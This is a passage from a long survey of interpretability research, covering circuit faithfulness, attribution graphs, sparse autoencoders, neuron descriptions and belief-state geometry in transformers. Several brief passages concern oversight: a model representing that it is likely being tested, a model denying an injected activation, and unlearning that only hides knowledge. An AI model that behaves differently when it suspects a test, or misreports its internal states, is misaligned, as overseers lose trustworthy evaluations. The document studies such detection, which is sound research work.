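The heads also had substitutes. When Wang and colleagues removed every name mover, the gap between the names shrank by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing something else took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then tested it more strictly by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the removed heads were random or all of one type, but a search for the worst possible set found cases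 where they differed by 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. Judged by faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit without the backup heads would have looked better than the full circuit, because its score was closer to the full model's (within 0.1), but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete.

The 87% also depends on how researchers do the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes that other researchers might reasonably have made. They removed individual connections instead of whole heads, or swapped in activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full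 model did.

A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model's gap is 1 on one sentence and 5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so dividing one average by the other gives the circuit a score of 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

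Another of Miller and colleagues' experiments suggests that faithfulness scores can still be meaningful. It used a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each letter. Swapping in activations from another input changes nothing, because position is the same for every input, so the connection looks irrelevant. Setting the connection to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection look essential. When Miller and colleagues used one kind of ablation consistently, three automatic methods all found exactly the right circuit. A circuit is therefore well defined only relative to a test, and the test partly determines what the circuit is supposed to explain.

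Averaging over sentences with three names preserves whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name at all. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such sentences right, although Wang and colleagues found that it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Presumably the model often ranks some other word above both names, and the circuit doesn't explain why.

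### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers tried to trace whole answers through a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, began with the layers that Wang and colleagues had left unexplained. They trained a substitute for these layers that reproduces their output using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Then, for a single prompt, they held attention where the original model had put it and added a correction for whatever the substitute got wrong. With all this fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is easy to calculate:

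contribution of feature s to the input of feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. Researchers remove the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

In one example, Claude had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although Claude produces one word at a time, the graph showed that it had candidate rhymes before it wrote any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the last word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending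 in "habit", and when they activated "green" there, it wrote a different line that ended in "green".

This is a small version of what Wentworth calls retargeting the search. The researchers changed only the target word, and the model wrote the rest of the line to lead to it. This is much weaker evidence that a model has a search process that could take any goal, because the targets were all single words and the model could already write lines that end in a given word.

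Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph covers a single prompt, and its correction terms represent unexplained computation. The method also takes attention as given, so it can't show why a head attends to one word rather than another, which is the most interesting part of the mechanism for the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues explained the heads but left out the layers between them, while attribution graphs cover those layers but don't explain the heads' attention.

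Later work at Anthropic addressed some of what was missing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose. They found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The 48.1% score is close to chance, which is consistent with the mechanism keeping the correct answer from reaching later steps. But a model that deliberately chose the wrong answer about half the time would score about the same, so the score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

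### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Interventions like these show that an explanation has got something right, but they don't rule out other explanations that would also have passed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for other explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. Like the little network with the "both" feature, this network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but it has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

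They first deleted different combinations of the network's parts and found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. Next, they started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found both, in 159 different arrangements. Every arrangement passed a strict test in which changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm.

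As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer competing explanations, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably want somebody to demonstrate this before anyone relies on it.

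Some of the 45,543 explanations would probably fail stricter tests. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers after the researchers deleted the rest of the network. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, either copy passes on its own, but the complete explanation includes both. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test for this situation.

An intervention can distinguish explanations that agree on every ordinary input. The network from the first section has neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. We count an output above ½ as a 1 and any other output as a 0. Suppose we read h₁ > 0 as "at least one input is on" and h₂ > 0 as "both are on". One explanation is that the network gives a 1 when the first statement is true and the second is false. Another is that it gives a 1 when exactly one of the statements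 is true. These agree on all four possible inputs, because both inputs can't be on unless at least one is. But we can take h₁ = 0 from a run where neither input is on and h₂ = 1 from a run where both are. The first explanation then predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. The network outputs 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as a 0, so the second explanation is wrong.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends tests of this general kind to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. These tests clearly help, but Méloux and colleagues' 159 arrangements had already passed one.

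A common reply is that evidence never singles out one theory in any science. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network. This seems right for explanations that agree about everything anyone will ever want to know. The two formulations of mechanics agree even about systems nobody has observed, but two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that researchers have tried, and they could first disagree in a situation where it matters.

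Simplicity doesn't solve the problem either, since several explanations may tie for simplest. A theory of training might do better. CarolusRenniusVitellius thinks it is unclear what should count as a circuit, and sketches a way to define circuits as sets of parts that training selects together. The real circuit among the 85 in the small network would then be whichever one training had built as a unit. The sketch is incomplete, but it would let researchers identify the circuit from the network's training history instead of choosing one themselves.

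### When the interpretation does the computing

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

To see roughly why, imagine a layer that only holds copies of the inputs x₁ and x₂. A map with no restrictions can assign 1 to the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under this map, the layer contains the feature "exactly one input is on". The feature even passes an intervention test, because when we switch it on by setting the activations to (1, 0), the rest of the network responds as it should when exactly one input is on. But the map computes this feature, not the layer. More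 generally, if a layer keeps enough information to tell the inputs apart, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input and run any algorithm on it, making that algorithm's steps appear to be in the network.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which compare a fixed weighted sum of the activations with a threshold t. A linear map cannot find "exactly one" in the copied inputs. To give a 1 when either input alone is 1, it would need w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t. To give a 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), it would need t ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. No weights satisfy all of these conditions. But a linear map can read the answer from the little network's hidden neurons as h₁ − 2h₂, because those neurons have already done most of the computation.

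Allowing only linear maps works only if networks store their features linearly. Otherwise, researchers will miss the nonlinear features unless they allow more complicated maps, and then they need a rule for how complicated a map can be. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled rule. ARC's surprise accounting might supply one, since it counts an explanation's own complexity against it. If an entire algorithm were hidden in the map, every bit of the algorithm would count, and the explanation would be no simpler than the algorithm alone. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model, where even counting the bits would be difficult.

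### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate overlapping features, use linear directions and have an identifiability problem of their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, in the same order. The two autoencoders in each pair differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the features of one autoencoder to those of the other as closely as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two were within about 46 degrees of each other.

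The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features made sense to a reader, so a single autoencoder probably misses much that another would find. Older autoencoder designs were more consistent, and earlier studies with fewer features reported more than 90% agreement.

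Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and then use the list to check for properties such as the model never lying. If the list changes with the random seed, nobody can be sure that the relevant feature is on it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as those the model "truly" uses.

A larger study makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

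The unstable features also had structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of them from different seeds covered the same small region of the activations but divided it up differently, much as one person might describe positions on a field using north and east while another uses northeast and northwest. The region is therefore identifiable even though the individual features are not. The rarity of the unstable features is a little worrying for safety, because a feature that is active only when a model has a chance to do serious harm would also be rare, and its average effect on predicting ordinary text would be tiny.

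### Readable neurons

If individual neurons are understandable, researchers can skip the autoencoder, and the seed problem goes away because everyone who examines a trained network finds the same neurons. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in late 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

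The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job and how much weight one gives to weak activations. Cammarata describes one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not watched the neuron develop could easily count two unrelated jobs instead of one. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

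Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neuron descriptions more demandingly. They had AI agents write a short description of what a neuron does. Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion words and word fragments of ordinary text.

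Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a fairly small share of the neurons accounts for most of the model's performance at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models of different sizes need to keep the increase in loss to the same 2.9%. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied sends each word through only some of its neurons, while 17 of the 23 send it through all of them. Within each family of these 17, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A description of all those neurons would not be an explanation anyone could follow.

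A particular behaviour may need far fewer components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of plain neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing them. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

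Readable neurons also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to study "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who tested only the model's answers would have thought it was gone. However, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did.

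None of this makes explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues built their 85 circuits from the individual neurons of a small network that had no superposition. Researchers who agree on the parts can still disagree about which of them form the mechanism and what algorithm they carry out. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different concern, noting that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Descriptions that work well on ordinary text may not work in the unusual situations where such behaviour would appear.

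### Descriptions in plain English

Other recent tools turn activations into words without tracing how the model produced those activations. Anthropic's J-lens identifies the words that a pattern of activations would eventually make more likely. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. For the output h₁ − 2h₂, the Jacobian is 1 and −2. In a large network it varies with the input, so the J-lens averages it over many positions in many texts. This gives a single linear map for each layer, which researchers can use to read out the concepts present partway through the model's processing.

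Averaging makes the map simple but less accurate. A neuron that computes max(0, z) has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. If it is active half the time, its average slope is 0.5, which never matches its actual slope. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by sorting activations into groups, calculating a separate average for each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. Their version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

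The J-lens also accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to a statement by Anthropic that Viswanath quotes. Viswanath split a Llama model's activations for various concepts into the part the J-lens can read and the part it cannot, then injected each part into the model. The unreadable part still affected the model, even though its responses denied that anything had been injected.

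Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into text, can recover some of what the J-lens misses. They make interpretability much more convenient, since a researcher can read a sentence instead of studying thousands of features. But Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because a tool that writes fluent English about activations must encode a lot of knowledge about language and the world, which makes it far more powerful than a linear map. If an activation contains enough information about the conversation so far, the tool could infer what a sensible model would be thinking and output that. The description might be true, or it might be a good guess that is unrelated to the model's own computation. Interventions can help distinguish these cases too. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", as its description states, then changing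 that part of the activation should change the line.

Even an accurate description leaves the mechanism unexplained. Finding that a model represents its situation as a likely test is very useful for monitoring it, and the pragmatic researchers at Google DeepMind would be satisfied if the finding helped. But it doesn't tell them what led to that representation or whether the tool will be able to read the next model's representations.

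### Which standards the gaps offend

The three theory-first groups (MIRI, Wentworth and Lorell, and ARC) would object to different things. None of them appears to have assessed these findings in detail, so we have to infer their objections from their published standards.

MIRI would mainly object that these explanations are incomplete, as it did with Transluce's work. Descriptions that can replace a neuron and repair 73% of the damage give much more than a rough idea of what the neuron relates to, but Deep Blue's engineers understood their numbers better than this. The couplet result is more impressive by Soares's standards, because the researchers located something like an aim and changed it. He would probably reply that a rhyme is an easy concept, and that his doubts were about difficult concepts in a much more capable system.

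A lack of uniqueness is more serious for Wentworth and Lorell. Retargeting a model's search requires connecting it to one particular concept. If two autoencoders trained on the same model produce different versions of "what the user intends", the choice between them could determine what the model pursues. Wentworth also wanted tools that keep working when a network's design or training changes, but many autoencoder features disappear when only the autoencoder's random seed changes. The stable features and the reproducible regions are better candidates for natural latents because independent attempts recover them. An explanation could leave out most of the network and still satisfy this school if it reliably identified the target and the search.

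ARC has little reason to mind if several explanations fit, because two explanations that give equally accurate estimates for the same amount of computation are equally good for its purposes, even if they describe the network's algorithm differently. But it would reject the indirect-object circuit as incomplete, for much the same reason it rejected its own account of the 432-parameter network. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by running the circuit on sample sentences, and nobody can yet deduce from GPT-2's weights how often the model will choose Mary.

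## Can theory predict a network's internal structure in advance?

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by searching GPT-2, and they had no theory that could have predicted its structure. Even for modular addition, researchers derived the waves from margin maximization only after seeing them in trained networks. Calculating what a network should contain before examining the network to check is much more impressive. Computational mechanics and singular learning theory have made this partly possible. The first describes what an ideal predictor must keep track of, and the second describes which solutions a learner favours. Theory-first researchers have more reason to accept findings predicted in advance than any others.

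### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.1. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, you need to keep a running probability b that the machine is in state A. By Bayes' rule, seeing a 1 changes it to

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.2(1 − b))

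Starting from even odds, this gives 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. But the machine may now switch states, so the probability that it will be in state A for the next symbol is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 ≈ 0.75.

| Symbols so far | Probability of state A | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
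| 0, 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order. The later symbol counts for more because the machine has had less time to switch since emitting it.

A process like this is a hidden Markov model, and an ideal observer's probabilities for its hidden states are called a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves all the points by its own rule, which squeezes the whole set into a smaller, distorted copy. Repeated updates often produce a fractal, a shape made of ever smaller copies of itself. Anyone who knows the process can calculate this shape without training a network.

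### Looking for the fractal

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this shape. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state has its own most likely symbol, which it emits 85% of the time, and at each step the process has a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two states.

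The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3. After each symbol, the model's last layer holds 64 activations. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for every sequence, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 activations that best reproduced it. The resulting points formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 from its correct position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

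Regression can force data into a shape, so the researchers ran several checks. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states among the sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

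However, one reader of the original forum post noticed a weakness in Mess3 as a test. In the two-state example, the chance that the next symbol is 1 equals 0.2 + 0.7b, so anyone who can read this prediction off the activations can also calculate the belief. Beliefs in Mess3 can be recovered from predictions in the same way. The fractal might therefore show only that the network represents the predictions it was trained to make.

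Shai and colleagues addressed this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but the network has to store the first to predict the third. Many of the 36 belief states therefore imply the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the network. The theory's predicted distances matched these with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Distances between next-symbol predictions matched them with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore represented differences that did not affect its next output.

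This second shape appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all four layers. The theory allows for this because it specifies what a network must represent but not where. That limits its use for anyone who wants to find a particular concept and change it.

### Was the result inevitable?

Some readers did not find the result surprising. One argued that any system that predicts a process well must model its hidden state, and an advocate of computational mechanics agreed that the result follows almost immediately from the definitions. They are largely right about what information the network must hold. Recurrent networks carry a single memory from one symbol to the next, and an existing theorem implies that this memory contains everything relevant to the future if the network predicts optimally. Shai and colleagues say this is less obvious for transformers, which can look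 back at all the earlier symbols.

But no theorem required the belief states to be readable as weighted sums of activations. A transformer built by hand solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. So researchers had to discover by experiment that training produces a linear representation, and the theory does not yet explain why it does.

Theory-first researchers value a result more if it was nearly inevitable. Newton's theory is valuable because it shows that, given gravity, a planet's orbit could hardly have been anything else. A result that follows from the task should hold for any network that does the task well, whatever its design. Richens and colleagues proved something similar about capable agents, but they recovered the world model from the agents' behaviour, whereas Shai and colleagues found one in a network's activations.

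At first Wentworth told other readers to be less excited, because he thought the fractal came mostly from the way the researchers had plotted their data. Shai explained that it was simply a linear projection of the activations, and Wentworth withdrew the criticism. He and Lorell then wrote an explainer calling the work potentially a big deal. They agreed that finding the probabilities in the network was not very surprising. They were more excited about doing the reverse, by searching a network trained on real data for sets of activations that contain smaller copies of themselves, and using those to work out which hidden variables the network tracks. For them, the hard part of interpretability is finding out what a network's internal signals represent in the outside world.

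This is one of the warmest responses by theory-first researchers to a finding about a trained network, but much of their enthusiasm was for a method that nobody had developed. They also warned that the fractal was noisy even in this tiny case, so it would be hard to spot without knowing what to look for. The result also doesn't confirm their own theory, because a belief state is not a natural latent. It does mediate between past and future, since nothing else about the past helps to predict what comes next, but you generally can't work it out from the future alone.

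### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Shai and colleagues had found the belief states but had not tested how the network calculates them. Bayesian updating goes through the symbols in order, with each update depending on the last, whereas attention handles all the earlier symbols at once and adds up a separate contribution from each.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, worked out what Bayes' rule becomes under this restriction. You start with the probabilities you would assign before seeing anything, then add a correction for each symbol, calculated as if you had seen only that symbol. In the two-state example, a 1 that has just appeared adds 0.25 to the probability of state A. The correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 for each step further back, because the machine has had another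 chance to switch states, so a 1 one step earlier adds 0.20. Two 1s in a row therefore give 0.96 instead of the correct 0.85. Three give 1.12, which is impossible for a probability, so the rest of the network has to correct the total.

For Mess3, if the chance of moving to each other state is x, the corrections should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15, attention should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step back. A trained transformer's attention followed this pattern closely and depended very little on which symbols appeared. The equations also gave the vectors that attention adds together and the shape of the activations right afterwards, which is a different fractal.

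The researchers saw the second fractal before they could explain it, so strictly speaking they didn't predict it. But they now have a formula that connects the process, the transformer's design and the numbers inside it. They can use it to calculate how the attention should change when x changes, before training a new network. This is closer to Newton's kind of theory than most interpretability findings are, though it covers only one simple family of processes.

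A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's explainer asked whether networks would still track belief states that they did not have room for. Ten independent variables with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so a belief state covering all of them needs 59,048 numbers. Someone guessed in reply that networks would track independent variables separately, which takes two numbers per variable, or 20 in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) later found that networks do this.

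In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the result to two processes that react to each other's outputs. They proved that beliefs about the two processes remain separable if they start out that way. A transformer trained on the combined output represented these beliefs separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one process with the belief a different sequence would have produced, which closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those the new belief implied. However, they could not steer every process this way, and the separation can break down when an observer sees only a coarser version of the symbols.

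### What a probe can find in an untrained network

Replacing beliefs is important because a good regression fit can be weak evidence that a network has learned them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes 15 small transformers that predicted hidden Markov models almost perfectly. Linear probes, which are regressions like the one Shai and colleagues used, recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.925 on easy processes, 0.849 on medium ones and 0.777 on hard ones. But the probes did about as well on an untrained transformer.

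One likely reason is that the last few symbols largely determine the belief state. Even random weights pass information about recent symbols into the activations, and the regression can combine that information. On one measure, using only the last four symbols worked at least as well as using the trained activations. The shuffling test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the activations contain relevant information about the input. Shai and colleagues' fit improved during training, which is better evidence. However, interventions are the most direct way to show that a network uses its belief states.

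In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues used probes and interventions to study six ordinary language models. They prompted each one, without extra training, with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, such as "F Q V F Q". They used 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed and therefore unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The best probe for each process and model had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the correct next-letter predictions would provide.

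When the researchers overwrote a belief state in the later layers, the model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is the best evidence so far that the theory applies to networks that weren't trained to test it. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and they can't rule out that the interventions worked by changing the part of the belief state that determines the next letter. The network might also represent some other feature from which the probe can calculate beliefs.

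### The hidden states behind human text

The researchers knew the hidden process in all these experiments, but nobody knows the one behind human writing. In principle, some hidden Markov model could generate any text if allowed infinitely many states, but this doesn't help identify the states. A belief state for natural language would also have far more dimensions than a network has room for, so the network would have to compress it, and the theory does not yet predict what the network would leave out.

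*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries the reverse search that Wentworth and Lorell hoped for. It looks in large language models for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and reports two promising groups but calls the findings preliminary. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), one language model writes ordinary text while researchers steer it along one of eight feature directions, switching between them according to a hidden Markov process they chose. The text looks natural, but the researchers know one of the variables behind it and can check whether another model tracks it.

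Three hidden states are also far from the concepts that worry MIRI. If testing affects the text, computational mechanics could show that a model represents the probability that someone is testing it, but would not by itself reveal the model's goals. In a later review of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the forum post that introduced the work, Shai calls the programme a bet that could fail to be useful at scale.

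### Which solution will training choose?

Many networks can make the same predictions, and computational mechanics doesn't determine which of them training will produce. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory addresses this, starting from the fact that different weights can compute the same function. In the first section's network with the "both" feature, for example, you could double everything going into h₂ and halve its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 without changing the output. Solutions with more of this freedom take up more of the space of possible weights.

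The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of weights near a solution with loss within ε of the solution's own shrinks as ε does. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For example, if a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the weights within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a² and b can be anything between −1 and 1, they form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. In general, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains, λ is half the number of weights when the data determine all of them, and each free direction lowers it.

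A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on the data. With n examples, it tends to favour the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss. If two solutions have the same loss but one has a λ of 3 and the other a λ of 4, then after 10,000 examples the odds favour the first by roughly 10,000 to 1. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity. A law of this kind could in principle settle which of the first section's two networks a learner will end up with.

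The formula also implies that learning can happen in stages. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30. The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 20,000 examples, then switches quite suddenly to the complex one.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ over 50,000 steps of a small language model's ordinary training. They divided the training into five stages at the points where λ levelled off, at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarizes what happened in each. In the first stage the model learned common pairs of word fragments, and in the second it learned longer combinations, including some with gaps. In the third it began to form attention heads that look at the previous word fragment, and in the fourth it began to form induction heads, which continue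 repeated sequences. Nobody identified the main change in the fifth.

This helps researchers detect when something important is happening inside a network, but the theory did not predict when the stages would occur or what the model would learn in them. Researchers had to examine the model to find out. The theory also assumes a learner that considers all possible weights, while real training follows a single path through them. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to stages in ordinary training is still a conjecture. Exact values of λ are also hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this generally requires a separate mathematical analysis for each kind of model.

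### The lesson of renormalization

In a discussion of ARC's work, a commenter with a background in mathematics argued that good theory usually comes from contact with real systems. The commenter's main example was renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to work out how a system's behaviour changes with scale.

Physicists developed these methods partly to explain measurements. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between its liquid and gas disappears. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim showed that in several quite different fluids this difference shrinks roughly as the cube root of the distance from that temperature. Some magnets lose their magnetization in nearly the same way. Lev Landau's general theory of such changes had predicted a square root, and physicists could not properly explain the discrepancy until Kenneth Wilson's work on renormalization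 in the early 1970s.

The basic idea is easiest to see in a long row of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Let K measure how strongly neighbours tend to agree. If you average over the possible directions of every second magnet, the remaining ones behave like another row of the same kind, with a new strength K′:

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, then 0.35, and eventually to almost zero. Seen from far enough away, the row looks random whatever its original strength. The calculation is much harder in three dimensions, but it similarly shows that fluids and magnets share behaviour because most of their differences stop mattering at large scales.

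The commenter thought that Landau's generation would not have got far if it had tried to analyse magnet-like systems in general, without working up from real ones. Physicists learned from observation which class of systems had simple laws. The commenter felt that ARC was sometimes too quick to push through a mathematical obstacle when it should have reconsidered what the mathematics was meant to describe. Someone replying on ARC's behalf said that the two sides did not disagree much, and that ARC was already working on toy systems to learn from applying its ideas.

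The history of belief-state research supports the commenter. Computational mechanics is decades old, and Shai writes that he was interested in it for ten years as a neuroscientist but never made it useful for studying brains. It became useful once he could train a network on a known process and examine every activation. Even then, the theory had not predicted that the belief states would be linear or that attention would produce a second fractal.

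Theory-first researchers might reply that regularities found in today's networks could disappear in more capable ones. The commenter answered that this depends on the kind of assumption a theory makes. If a theory requires some quantity to be exactly zero, a tiny change can break it. Renormalization relies on assumptions that survive small changes, so its results hold for a range of systems similar to the ones physicists measured. This is a good reason not to dismiss theories built on current networks, but it doesn't establish how wide that range is. The commenter accepted that a new design or a large increase in complexity could take a network outside the range, and expected the theory's failure to be easy to notice.

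## Would the understanding carry over to a more capable system?

An explanation could be true of every network anyone has studied and still fail for a more capable one. The commenter who defended renormalization expected people to notice such a failure easily, but on Yudkowsky's first critical try they would notice too late. This risk is probably the best reason a theory-first researcher has for rejecting findings that pass every other test.

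### Beyond the range of the evidence

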